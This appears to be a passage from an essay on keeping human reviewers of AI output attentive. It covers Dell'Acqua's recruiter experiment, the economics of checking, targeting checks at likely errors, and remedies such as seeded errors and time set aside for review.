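Dell'Acqua's experiment tested whether people try less when the AI is better. Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants for a software job to interview, judging them only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters received perfect predictions, an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75%, or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it before the 32 decisions that counted.

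Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application and opened more of its sections than those with the 85% system, although the difference in time was clearer. They also followed the AI less often. This fits the reward formula, since the 75% system made more errors for them to find.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Collins calculates that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the better one. The one-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be chance, and the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence. Collins adds that the instructions described the better AI more warmly as well as giving it a higher percentage, so the wording may have affected how hard people tried. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more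 optimistic about the results on time and effort.

The recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy on top of their hourly rate. If the bonus rose evenly with the number of correct decisions, each correct decision was worth about 63 cents. With an AI that was wrong 15% of the time, a perfect check would have added an average of 9 cents to the bonus, which is what the typical recruiter charged for eight seconds of work. With the weaker AI, it would have added 16 cents, or 14 seconds' worth. Neither group had much financial reason to check, so recruiters who read closely must have had other motives. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive but didn't test any.

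Dell'Acqua also concludes that the best results may sometimes require a worse AI. The experiment only weakly supports this, because following the 85% system without review would have beaten both groups by about ten points. Collins takes this as a reason to remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks. For an employer who still needs human reviewers, seeded errors give them more mistakes to find, as a worse AI would, without letting those mistakes through.

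### Checking fewer items

Concentrating checks where errors are likely can also make them worthwhile. Knowledge at Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose 1,000 items contain 10 errors, and 9 of them fall in a recognisable group of 100 difficult items. The error rate in that group is 9%, so the reward for finding an error needed to make a $2 check worthwhile drops from $200 to about $22.

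*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found experimental support for dividing the work this way. People put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's prediction on those uncertain cases had almost no benefit. The policy depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, so an employer who adopts it should keep re-checking a random sample of the automated cases.

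*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI had given to 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses. These findings are opinions rather than counts of errors caught, but frustrated reviewers are unlikely to stay careful for long.

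Some employers may decide that careful work isn't worth paying for at all. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a firm that sees only whether a job succeeds, not how hard the worker tried. They assume that AI makes adequate work much easier but careful work only a little easier. An invented example follows their model:

1. Careful work always succeeds and costs the worker $10 of effort. Adequate work succeeds 80% of the time and costs $6. Success is worth $100 to the firm.
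2. The firm pays only for success. Careful work is better for the worker if the wage $w$ satisfies $w - 10 \ge 0.8w - 6$, so the wage must be at least $20. The firm keeps $80. If it paid $6 for adequate work instead, it would keep $74 on average, so it pays for care.
3. AI cuts the effort cost of careful work to $9 and of adequate work to $2. The wage needed for careful work rises to $35, which leaves the firm $65. Adequate work now leaves it $78, so the firm stops paying for care.

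Although AI made the work easier, the firm earns $2 less than before, and the worker loses the $10 by which the old wage exceeded the effort. Better measurement could reverse this. If the firm based pay on a seeded test that adequate work passed only half the time, a $14 wage would be enough to make careful work worthwhile for the worker, and the firm would keep $86 before the cost of the test. The model is theoretical, and whether AI widens the gap between adequate and careful effort probably varies by job.

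### Remedies for managers

The ICO's earlier guidance on AI recommends training reviewers to explain why they agree with the AI, as well as why they disagree. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that people in high-stakes work justify each decision in their own words, and that the software make them stop and think before taking actions with serious consequences. They don't test either idea. Explaining every decision would take a loan officer too long, but a bank could ask for a reason on a random tenth of files, whichever way the officer decided. The reason should name something a colleague can verify, such as the income on a payslip.

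Protecting reviewers who reject an AI's output is also mostly a proposal. The case for it rests on testimony, such as that of naviHealth's former case managers, and on the reasoning that people avoid doing what they are penalized for. No study described here compares reviewers with and without such protection. In practice, managers could count an override against a reviewer only if a colleague, without knowing who had decided what, found it unreasonable. Seeded errors also help, because managers can be certain that rejecting them was right and can praise the reviewers who did so.

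Counting review as work means setting aside hours for it and lowering other targets to match. Of the four remedies, this one has the best evidence, though most of it is indirect. The patent and Pap smear studies suggest that people check less carefully when they have less time, but the studies don't show how much time a reviewer of AI-written code or loan decisions needs. An employer can find out by giving some reviewers more time than others and comparing the two groups' scores on the same kinds of seeded errors.

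Extra hours may achieve little if people spend them in one long, monotonous session. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue, but they don't test these measures. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes, but the researchers didn't examine whether this helped screeners find more threats.

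Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that employers should remove usage targets for the people who approve AI output, and this costs an employer little to try. The MedTech study compared two quotas but didn't observe whether anybody checked the answers. Dell'Acqua varied the AI's accuracy, and the smear studies varied the pace of work. None of these studies measured how many errors people catch while trying to meet an AI usage quota.

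An employer with a quota could run that experiment by randomly exempting some reviewers from it, leaving their other duties unchanged, and planting 20 errors in each person's work. With 35 reviewers in each group, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the average detection rate from 60% to 50%, assuming reviewers' true rates typically differ by about ten percentage points. The employer should also count wrongly rejected items and record how much each group uses AI, since the quota might affect both how well people know the system and how much time they have to check it.
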